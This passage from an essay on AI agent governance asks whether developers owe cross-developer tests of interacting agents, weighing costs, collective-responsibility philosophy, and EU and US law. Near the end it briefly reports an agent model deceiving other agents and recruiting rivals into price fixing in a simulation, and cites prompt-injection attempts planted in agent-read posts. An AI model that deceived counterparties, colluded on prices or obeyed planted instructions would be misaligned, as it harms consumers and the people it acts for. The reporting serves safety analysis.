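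According to van de Poel and colleagues in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, someone with a forward-looking obligation ought to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Seeing to it that a market is well-behaved is too much to ask of a developer, since it controls only one of the agents in that market. *The Food Warden*, a paper on synthetic biology, uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between responsibilities, which prescribe outcomes, and duties, which prescribe definite actions. A developer can't guarantee how its agent and a rival's will behave together, but it can run a test and act on the result.

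The conditions for forward-looking responsibility are also easier to meet. According to *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, another paper on antibiotic resistance, it must be reasonable to expect that a party's actions will cause certain outcomes, and the party must be aware of those outcomes and able to improve them. The party need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Two developers of pricing agents may both meet these conditions before release. After prices have risen, each can say that the other could have prevented it, and each has only its own logs. This makes blame hard to assign, but it doesn't remove the earlier duty. The fact that either could have prevented the harm is a reason to think both had a duty to try.

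Collins gives an example in which someone breaks a duty without deserving blame. A man pours poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing it is gin. He has broken his duty not to poison his friend and should apologise or make amends. A developer that tested carefully but missed a fault may be in much the same position towards the people the fault harmed.

A developer can be blamed for breaking a duty to test, because it is easy to tell who released an agent without a test, even if it is impossible to tell who caused a high price. This answers the objection that a duty is worth little if nobody can be blamed for breaking it. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, makes a related complaint that theories separating group responsibility from blame risk making that responsibility toothless. Cooper and colleagues write that accepted standards of care give people a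 baseline for judging departures from good practice. Once developers agree on what a reasonable cross-developer test involves, a company that leaves it out is individually at fault.

### What a test is worth

The third step of the argument requires a cost in proportion to the harm, and a worked example shows how to compare them. Suppose that two developers are about to release agents that will deal with each other. There is a 2 per cent chance that the combination has a serious fault, which would cost $100 million. A test finds the fault, if there is one, half the time. Once somebody has found it, there is an 80 per cent chance that a repair is possible. The value of one test is the loss it can be expected to prevent:

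0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million = $0.8 million

If the second developer also runs an independent test, it adds something only when the first test misses the fault, which happens half the time. The second test is therefore worth another $0.4 million, assuming that if one developer can't repair a fault, the other can't either. If each test costs $0.5 million, the first brings a net gain of $0.3 million and the second a net loss of $0.1 million, so only one test is justified.

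Each developer would rather the other ran the test, because it protects both but only the tester pays. Suppose each would bear half of any loss. The table shows their expected gains, in millions of dollars, compared with nobody testing.

| Who tests | Developer A | Developer B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both, separately | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
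| One test, with the cost shared | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A developer that tests alone spends $0.5 million and saves itself only $0.4 million. Each developer is better off not testing, whatever the other does. If both follow their own interests, neither will test, even though two wasteful separate tests would leave both better off. Testing alone would save a developer money only if it bore more than 62.5 per cent of the loss.

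Developers often bear much less than half of the loss, and when the loss consists of high prices, they may bear none of it. A test would then save them nothing, but it would still be worth $0.8 million to everyone combined. A moral duty adds the most in this case, because developers have no self-interested reason to test.

Even if both developers cared about the whole $100 million, each would want to test if it expected the other not to, and otherwise to leave the work to the other. If they didn't communicate, both might test or neither might. Either could prevent this by telling the other what it planned to do.

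All these figures are invented, and small changes to them alter the conclusion. If the chance of a fault were below 1.25 per cent, a $0.5 million test would not be worth running. If the loss were above $125 million, the second test would be worth running too. Developers rarely know the chance of a fault to within a factor of ten, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

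### Leaving it to someone else

It is sensible to leave each company to fix the faults it can find alone, such as an agent that spends more than its budget. But some faults arise only when systems interact, as the booksellers' spiral showed. A developer might argue that there would be nothing left to test if every company made its own system safe, but that argument fails for these faults.

The objection is partly right, because the second test in the example added only half as much as the first. A developer may therefore owe less testing when somebody else has already tested the same combination. But to rely on that test, it has to know that the test took place, which versions were used, and what the results were. Believing that the other company is careful isn't enough, since that company may believe the same about the developer and have tested nothing.

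Developers could also leave the testing to deployers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes an unsettled question about whether the duty to remedy a harm falls on those who caused it or on those most able to prevent it. Here it probably falls on both. If a thousand deployers each paid $0.5 million to test the same agent against the same popular rival, they would spend $500 million to learn what the developer could have learned by testing once. Deployers would still have to test what is specific to them, such as the wording of their instructions, which changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

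Developers should try to prevent harm even when the other system is at fault, though some object that the fault excuses them. If a rival's agent lies about its stock, the rival ought to correct the agent, and the developer whose agent believed the lie can fairly complain. But drivers who have right of way still brake for someone who runs a red light, because preventing an injury matters more than who is at fault. In other cases, neither system may be at fault. In Lee's simulated markets, Gemini opened with high prices and Claude seemed to follow its rivals, and neither habit is wrong in itself.

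The complaint does limit what a developer owes. If careful companies always adapted their agents to defects in careless companies' agents, the careless companies would have less reason to improve. So a developer that finds a fault in a competitor's agent should tell the competitor, and it need not redesign its own product to compensate for every defect in other companies' products. However, it may not release an agent that it knows will interact with the defect to harm third parties when an easy change to that agent would prevent the harm.

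### Small developers and weak tests

A half-million-dollar test is a minor expense for a large developer but could put a small one out of business. If every entrant had to test against every established product, few would enter, and the established companies would face less competition. Customers might then pay higher prices, which the test was meant to prevent.

The duty should therefore depend on how much harm an agent could do, which is often less for a small developer's agent. If the loss in the example were $10 million instead of $100 million, the same test would be worth $80,000, so the developer wouldn't owe a test costing $500,000. It might still owe a few days of trials against cheap, widely available models. Being small doesn't by itself exempt a developer, because a company with ten employees can release an agent that moves money for a million people. Large developers can also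 reduce the burden by making it cheap for entrants to test against their systems and by sharing results for the models that entrants build on.

The most technical objection is that such tests reveal too little for anyone to owe them. In the example, the test finds a fault only 1 per cent of the time, because there is seldom a fault to find and the test misses half of those that exist. A clean result is weak evidence. If the test gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to

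(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 per cent. The agents may also have changed within months.

A test can be worth its cost even if it nearly always finds nothing, as with smoke alarms and luggage scanners. But the objection holds for some tests. If the counterparty in the test imitates the real one so poorly that the chance of finding the fault falls below about 31 per cent, the test in the example is no longer worth $0.5 million. The developer should then look for a cheaper or better test, because it has no duty to test for its own sake.

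Weak tests can also do harm by reassuring people too much. Before the test, the expected loss was 2 per cent of $100 million, or $2 million. Suppose a clean result leads the developer to double the amount of money its agent can handle, which doubles the possible loss. The expected loss is now about 1 per cent of $200 million, which is $2 million again, so the developer has spent half a million dollars without making anyone safer. The duty therefore has to cover how a developer uses a result as well as how it obtains one.

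### When a developer cannot run the test

Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, and a developer can't test its agent against a competitor's system that it has no way to use. The practical obstacles range from contract terms to cost. Van de Poel and Sand raise a similar worry about new technologies, because nobody could have discovered some of their risks before they occurred. It seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for something they could neither control nor find out about.

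Lack of access doesn't always excuse a developer from testing, because the developer may have caused it. Smith treats culpable ignorance as one example of a wider class of cases in which an earlier wrong leaves someone unable to act well later. A developer that leaves two days for testing before a launch can't excuse itself by saying it had no time to ask a competitor for access. A developer also can't complain of being shut out if its own terms forbid competitors to test against its products.

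In many cases, however, a company really can't run the test alone, though two companies could easily run it together. Philosophers have discussed such cases for decades. In Petersson's example, an injured person lies trapped under a girder that any two bystanders could lift together but none could lift alone. Nobody lifts it, and the person dies. As Petersson recounts, Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together. They needn't have had a way of making decisions as a group, since their failure may have been that they didn't set one up.

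Critics doubt that the collection itself can be responsible. Stanley Bates pointed out that the groups in Held's examples all had at least an informal way of deciding. Petersson says that most of us would blame those who could have helped lift the girder and knowingly chose not to. We would not blame just any two people who failed to lift it, since that would include people who had no idea that anyone needed help. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* repeats another point from Bates, that a bystander who called for help and got no response is not part of the group that did nothing, and that once such people are set aside, only individuals who each failed to do their part remain.

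Collins reaches a similar practical result without giving duties to unorganised groups. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) she argues that when only an organised group could do what is needed and none exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once formed, the group has the duty to act. In a later book she broadens this into what she calls coordination duties. In *Group Duties* (2020), a review of that book, Gendreau explains that these duties arise when no other group is better able to meet the need. Each member must then respond to the others with the aim of bringing about the outcome or forming a group that can. Companies can hold such duties, because Collins counts as a moral agent any group that has a working procedure for making decisions and can consider moral reasons.

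A developer without access to the systems its own interacts with should probably ask the makers of the most important ones for a way to test against them, and say which harm it is worried about. It should offer its own system on the same terms and promise to report faults privately before publishing them. If a platform or a public institute could test the combination better than the developers can, the developer should give its system to that body instead of setting up a rival scheme. Until it gets access, it should test against the best stand-ins available.

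Collins's account also suggests how to make the offer. She distinguishes coalitions, whose members openly share a goal, from looser collections such as bankers, each of whom may want only to preserve their own bank. Competing developers are mostly in the bankers' position, so each has to act on what the others are likely to do rather than assume they will do their part. Offering "we will test if you will" suits this situation, because the company making the offer loses little if the other refuses, and the other has a reason to accept. Collins's examples of organised groups include corporations that fix prices, so competitors who meet to test pricing agents should discuss only the testing.

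If the other company refuses a joint test, the developer has met its duty to seek one, and the refusing company has failed in its own duty. But the danger remains, and under the first step of the argument, a developer that can't test must still take reasonable measures to reduce a foreseeable risk. It may have to limit what its agent can spend, keep the agent out of certain markets, or tell customers which combinations nobody has tried.

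Some dangers are beyond any such arrangement. Reid and colleagues describe gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, though they do not recommend policies. There are hundreds of developers, and the population of agents changes every week, so a group able to test all the agents together may never form voluntarily. In that case, a developer's duty is little more than to cooperate with whatever public body takes on the testing.

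### Where the duty is strong, weak or absent

The duty is strongest when there is good evidence that the harm can happen and the people who would suffer it have no say. The developer must also be able to test against the important counterparties, or close imitations of them, and to change its own agent if the result is bad. A company about to sell pricing agents to shops, in a market where two or three known products set most of the other prices, meets all these conditions if it can buy those products or reach an agreement with their makers. The duty is more pressing because the company and its customers might profit from high prices. If it releases the agent untested, it can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors didn't test either.

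The duty is weaker if the harm is only plausible, the sums are small, or the only counterparties available for testing are rough stand-ins for the deployed systems. A small company with a shopping agent that haggles over second-hand furniture might owe a few days of trials against several cheap models and a statement to users that the agent may get worse deals from some sellers than from others. It would not owe a formal study with every large developer. The duty is also weaker if a competitor has already tested the same versions together and shared the results with the developer.

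Developers do not owe this testing when their agent will not meet other companies' agents, as with a claims-sorting agent that exchanges data only with its owner's other systems. They also do not owe it when nobody could have suspected the danger, or when no available test has a useful chance of finding it. The last condition covers most of the speculative harms, such as agents that coordinate through hidden messages. A test's value depends on its chance of finding the fault as well as on the expected loss. Even if the expected loss is $10 million, as with a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, a test with almost no chance of finding the fault is worth almost nothing. Large developers may well have a duty to pay for research into better tests for these dangers, but that is a different duty from testing a particular agent before its release.

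## What law and industry practice require

None of the main European or American laws on AI and product safety expressly requires a developer to test its system together with a competitor's. But several European texts refer to other products or systems, and a few come close to requiring such a test.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles who pays when a defective product harms someone. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), is meant to keep dangerous consumer products off the market. The AI Act regulates AI according to risk, and developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

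| Provision | What it covers | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, Article 7 | Foreseeable effects of other products on the product | Nothing before release; a court considers the effects after harm |
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 6 | Foreseeable effects in both directions | An assessment before sale |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Faults arising from interaction with people or other systems | Measures to make a high-risk system resilient |
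| AI Act, Article 72(2) | Interaction with other AI systems | An analysis after release, where relevant |
| AI Act, Annex IV | How the system interacts with other software, including AI | Documentation |
| Code of Practice, Appendices 1.3 and 3 | Collusion, mis-coordination, conflict and other interactions | An assessment, and realistic tests of any systemic risk the developer identifies |

### Paying for harm in the EU

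Suppose one company's agent tidies the photographs on a family's phone and another company's agent manages the family's online storage. Each deletes a photograph if it finds a copy elsewhere. Either agent alone would leave one copy, but if both run at once, each may delete its own copy because it has found the other, and the family could lose all its photographs.

Under the Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. If two agents are both popular, their developers would have difficulty arguing that their combined use was unforeseeable.

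The directive does not require either developer to test the combination. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant has to prove a defect and that it caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A developer that tested carefully but missed the defect would therefore still be liable, so testing protects a developer only if it finds the defect in time.

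The directive partly addresses the problem of many hands. If both agents are defective, the family can claim its whole loss from either developer, and a court cannot reduce the award because a third party also contributed. The developer that pays can try to recover a share from the other. But this may not lead either developer to test, because one that expects to bear only half of any loss may save less by testing than the test costs. Joint liability gives it a stronger reason to test only if it expects to pay more than half in the end, perhaps because the other company is insolvent or hard to sue.

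A developer may also be responsible for defects in the other company's agent. The directive counts an interconnected digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the phone agent's developer had built in a connection to the storage agent and relied on it in this way, the developer could be liable for defects in both agents. An agent that the product happens to encounter on the internet would not normally count as a component.

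Developers have a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer can't use this defence just because it didn't look for the defect. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible at the time. A developer might argue that a fault was undiscoverable because a competitor kept its system private, but the argument would be weak if anyone could have bought that system. Countries can restrict the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

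The responsibility doesn't necessarily end at release. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of its product, and the court judges the product's safety as of the time that control ended, not when sales began. If the storage agent started deleting duplicates six months after the phone agent's release, the phone agent's developer might have to respond to the change. If its own software or its failure to supply a necessary safety update caused the defect, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose later.

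### Opening the other company's records

In the photograph example, neither developer can see the other's logs, and the family can't see either set. The directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

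Germany has gone further. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), its courts will be able to order companies outside the lawsuit, including software providers, to disclose evidence. A family suing the phone agent's developer might then obtain records from the storage company too. The storage company could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the phone agent. An independent expert can also examine sensitive material such as source code, at least initially without the opposing party seeing it. These measures may let a court reconstruct an interaction that neither developer could reconstruct alone, but only after somebody has been harmed.

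A developer's own test records could come out in the same way. A report that identified the deletion problem before release would be damaging if the developer had ignored it. Skipping tests to avoid creating such a report would still be a mistake, because a claimant doesn't need the report to win and the test might have prevented the claim.

### Which harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses. A shopper who paid too much because two sellers' agents kept prices high could not claim under it, and neither could someone whose agent had negotiated a bad deal. Companies cannot claim. The directive therefore covers the lost photographs but not the interaction effects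 with the best evidence, such as higher petrol margins.

National law may fill some of these gaps, but there will be no common EU rule. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Italy has since acted alone with a decree, in force from 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

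The Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some law firms give 9 December, the date in the original text before a May 2026 correction. Older products remain under the previous directive, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. Developers update AI products so often that few of these products are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

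EU countries had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many started late. In the summer of 2026 Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Eversheds Sutherland later counted only Hungary and Croatia, although Lithuania's parliament had adopted its law in June. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to wait for the national law.

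### Assessment before sale

The General Product Safety Regulation allows companies to sell only safe products, so it applies before a product causes harm. *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces the factors in Article 6, which require a company to consider how its product affects other products and how they affect it, if it is reasonably foreseeable that people will use them together. The Product Liability Directive's factors include only how other products affect the company's own. The regulation's version suits interacting agents better, because an agent may work perfectly while causing another company's agent to fail.

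Manufacturers must carry out and document an internal risk analysis before sale. Test reports can form part of that documentation, but the regulation does not require a test for every foreseeable combination of products. A company could sometimes assess the risk by reading the other product's specification. That is reasonable for a plug and a socket, but much less so for two language-model agents whose behaviour depends on what they say to each other.

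It is unclear how far the regulation covers software sold on its own. Mondaq, a legal publisher, quotes the definition of a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that is intended for consumers or likely to be used by them. This is broad enough to include an app, but the EU did not name software here as it did a year later in the Product Liability Directive. The safest view is that an agent is relevant under the regulation at least when it changes how a physical product works. If an energy-saving agent can switch off a heating system, the heating manufacturer has to consider that effect, whether or not the agent is a product.

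The regulation also covers only health and safety risks from consumer goods, so it would not apply to a pricing agent sold to shops. It applies in full only where no specific EU safety law does, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Within those limits, a missing assessment could affect a later claim, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage.

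### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in employment, education and essential services, as well as safety components of some regulated products. It covers systems that rank job applicants, for example. These systems will regularly process the output of other developers' products, because applicants increasingly use AI to write their applications.

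Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. Article 9 requires testing before release. Together, these articles are the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to test interactions. A developer that had never tested its application-ranking system on AI-written applications would struggle to show that the system was resilient to them. But the Act does not specify whose AI should write the test applications, so the developer could use its own model.

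The other two provisions are weaker. Article 72(2) requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with software outside it, including other AI systems. A developer could satisfy Annex IV with an accurate diagram, without running the systems together.

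These duties have also been delayed. According to Mondaq, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most shopping, booking and pricing agents will probably never count as high-risk.

### Whether the Code of Practice implies cross-developer testing

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers of these models can use the Code's Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with those rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Signing does not oblige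 a developer to make its model available to other developers for tests.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists possible sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. They include a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, its tendency towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and its interactions with them more generally. Signatories must consider such sources when they identify a model's systemic risks, and must then evaluate the model for each risk they identify.

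Appendix 3 requires these evaluations to have external validity, meaning the results must be a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It also requires developers to match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and surrounding software.

The case for reading a duty of cross-developer testing into this is fairly strong. A model can't collude alone, so testing whether it tends to collude requires at least one other system. If the developer expects customers to use its model to negotiate with other companies' agents, those agents are part of the context of use. Copies of the developer's own model can be poor substitutes for them, as Lee's mixed markets showed. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

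There are good arguments against this reading. Appendix 1.3 lists sources to consider but does not make testing for each one compulsory. The examples of matching the context of use concern the model's own tools and software, not the systems it will deal with. Documenting how a test differs from real use can help to show external validity, so a developer might test with copies and explain the difference. "Other AI systems" could also mean other systems from the same developer. Finally, a harm must be systemic to count. The four risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Inflated prices in one market are not among them, though signatories must also look for other risks, and the examples include economic security.

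On the more convincing reading of the Code, a signatory's duty to test depends on the risks it finds. If it identifies a systemic risk that arises through interaction, such as agents from several companies jointly attacking a power grid, it must run a reasonably reliable evaluation of that interaction. Testing its system against copies of itself might be enough for some risks, but the signatory would have to justify doing so. If it finds no such risk, the Code does not require it to test against competitors' systems. The AI Office, the EU body that receives signatories' reports, could still ask why a signatory had treated collusion or conflict as unimportant.

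CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe. The Code is voluntary, however, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

### Reasonable care in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety testing, so a developer's duty to people its product harms comes mainly from court decisions in individual states. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm.

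The leading case on testing is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court applying Texas law held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and test it, with research in proportion to the danger. A manufacturer could not defend itself by saying it didn't know of a danger that reasonable tests would have revealed.

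The legal duty to test resembles the moral argument for finding out about a risk before imposing it, but courts apply it more narrowly. Many American courts do not let someone sue over a missing test alone. The claimant must show that the test would have revealed a defect, or a danger that called for a warning, and that the defect or missing warning caused the harm. So if two developers skip the same test and only one developer's agent injures somebody, only that developer can be liable.

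*Borel* also concerned a material that was dangerous by itself. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a danger that came from parts made by other companies. Several manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos parts or insulation to work. They had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors who had worked with the equipment developed cancer.

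The Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. This was a middle position between the manufacturers, who argued that they owed no warning about parts they had not supplied, and the sailors' families, who argued that it was enough for the manufacturers to foresee the danger. The Court rejected a duty based on foreseeability alone because people can foreseeably use a product with many others.

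The decision is binding only in maritime cases and concerns warnings rather than tests, but its reasoning would still help a developer defend itself. A general-purpose assistant works without any particular competitor's agent, so it doesn't require one in the Court's sense. The Court did treat a product that is useless without a part as requiring that part, and a claimant could argue that a negotiating agent is useless without someone to negotiate with, but that could be a person or any of many other agents. The claimant's argument would be much stronger if the agent worked only through one named marketplace's system. European courts applying the Product Liability Directive would not need to decide whether the product required the other system, because the effect only has to be reasonably foreseeable.

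### Proving which system caused the harm

American courts have handled cases before in which any of several defendants could have caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and one of them hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose shot it was, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken could not identify which manufacturer had made it, so the same court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

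Interaction effects usually differ from *Summers*, where only one hunter had caused the eye injury. In the photograph example, both agents caused the loss, since the family would still have its pictures if either had behaved differently. Both developers therefore meet the usual test of causation, which is that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. The claimant's main difficulty will be proving that at least one of them was careless or sold a defective product, which may require logs from both.

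That test works badly for large groups of systems, such as the restaurant assistants, where removing one developer's product might change nothing. The court in *Borel* faced a similar problem because nobody could tell which exposures had caused the plaintiff's illness. It allowed the jury to hold each manufacturer responsible if its product had been a substantial cause. A developer with a tenth of the assistants might meet that standard, but one with a thousandth probably would not.

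As in Europe, the best-documented harms are the hardest to recover for. American negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses, so a customer who overpaid would usually have to rely on contract, consumer protection or competition law.

California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models do not require developers to test them against other companies' systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It refers to harm that a model causes together with other software only to exclude cases where the model did not materially contribute. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

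### What developers do

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Most of these tests involve one model at a time. Developers commonly test whether malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email can hijack an agent. This is useful preparation for a hostile counterparty, but a web page or email can't adapt to what the agent does, as another agent could.

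Some system cards describe tests in which a model talks to a copy of itself. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when Anthropic let two copies talk freely, they often drifted, unexpectedly, into expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. This result doesn't indicate how Claude would talk to GPT or Gemini.

Anthropic came closer to testing interactions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The card reported that, in one test environment with several agents, the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive the other participants when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, runs a simulation in which different models manage competing vending machines, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors into fixing prices. Such trials can therefore be run before or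 around a release. But the vending machines are simulated, and the competitors are models with standard tools, not the finished agents that companies sell.

Many companies that sell agents publish nothing that would let anyone judge their testing. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Companies may test more than they publish, so these figures don't prove that the testing wasn't done, but the lack of published information makes it hard for a competitor to rely on someone else having done it.

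### Why common practice does not settle the question

A developer sued for not testing against competitors' systems could point out that hardly any developers do. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof of it. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when the barges sank in a gale. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply receivers.

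Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. A reliable receiver cost little, and the tugs' masters would have heard the forecasts and taken shelter if they had had one. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device that is available, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Samwald and colleagues make a similar distinction in the Code of Practice. They define "best practice" as what developers generally accept and the "state of the art" as going beyond that, and they often require at least the state of the art.

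Hand later expressed the idea as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where he wrote that a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By this standard, omitting the first test in the earlier worked example would be negligent, even though the developer bore only half of the loss. The comparison includes everybody's losses.

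The radio analogy fits some kinds of cross-developer testing well and others poorly. Anyone can rent several leading models for a few dollars and, if the providers' terms of service allow it, have them bargain with a new agent for an afternoon. A developer of negotiating agents that skipped this test would be in much the same position as the tug owners. The analogy is weaker for a full test against a competitor's finished product, which requires the competitor's permission, because the tug owners could buy a receiver without asking a rival.

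## Choosing which systems and interactions to test

A developer can test its agent against only some of the systems the agent will meet, and which ones it chooses largely determines what the tests can find. Choosing well takes four steps: listing the channels through which the agent meets other systems, identifying the systems it is likely to meet, ranking the interactions by the harm they could do, and recording what the tests leave out.

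### A purchasing agent and ten sellers

Suppose a software company has built an agent that buys computer equipment for other businesses. It will negotiate with ten sellers, each using a sales agent built by a different company. The developer wants to try five scenarios:

1. a routine order
2. an urgent order for a scarce product
3. an order too large for any one seller to fill
4. an order with a budget below every seller's cost, where the right outcome is no deal
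5. an order during which the customer halves the agent's spending limit

The fifth scenario adapts a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues. A purchasing agent checks its $20,000 limit only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit.

The same scenario can end differently each time, so the developer plans 100 runs of each. Testing ten sellers separately in five scenarios takes 10 × 5 × 100 = 5,000 runs. But many businesses ask for three quotes, and an agent that negotiates with three sellers at once can use one seller's offer to press the others for a better one. Ten sellers form 120 groups of three, which would need 60,000 runs. Fifty sellers would form 19,600 groups and need 9.8 million runs.

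### Listing the channels

Direct messages are the easiest way for systems to interact that a tester can find, but they may not be the most common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Only six support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which is designed for communication between agents.

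Agents also interact through shared markets. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to an insurer or energy company when it cuts its price slightly. The company responds to the rush by raising its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. A thousand copies of the purchasing agent could cause the same cycle among the ten sellers without messaging each other.

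AI systems can also affect each other through shared web content, because an agent may treat text it reads as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the posts. A purchasing agent could encounter similar instructions in a product review.

Agents can also affect each other through shared tools and data. The purchasing agent might use a public price-comparison service that another company's agent wrote. Reid and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of Model Context Protocol servers in early 2025 and in 62 per cent a year later.

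The last item to list is reliance on the same underlying model, which can cause problems even between agents that have no contact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that occur when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same input. If the purchasing agent and a seller's agent run on the same model, an ambiguous delivery clause might mislead both, and neither would question it.

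### Identifying likely counterparties

Usage data from trial customers or an earlier version are a natural starting point, but they show more about what agents do than about whom they deal with. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls (requests to use a tool) by agents used by Anthropic's customers. Almost half were for software engineering, while areas such as finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. But Anthropic saw each action in isolation and could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated.

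Counterparties may also be hard to recognise as agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents have stable, published details that let a website verify their traffic, and that six explicitly imitate ordinary browser traffic. A developer's system may therefore be interacting with more agents than the developer can identify in its logs.

Market share helps to fill gaps in past data if the developer measures it among its own customers, because a seller with 2 per cent of the national market might receive 40 per cent of one customer's orders. The developer should also consider planned integrations, since a marketplace that its agent will join next month won't appear in past data. For each likely counterparty, the developer should record who built the counterparty's agent and which model that agent runs on, and will often have to ask for this information.

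### Ranking the interactions

The developer can then rank interactions by severity, frequency, speed and reversibility. One way to combine them is to estimate the loss that would build up before somebody stopped it:

loss per bad order × bad orders before anyone notices × share that nobody can reverse

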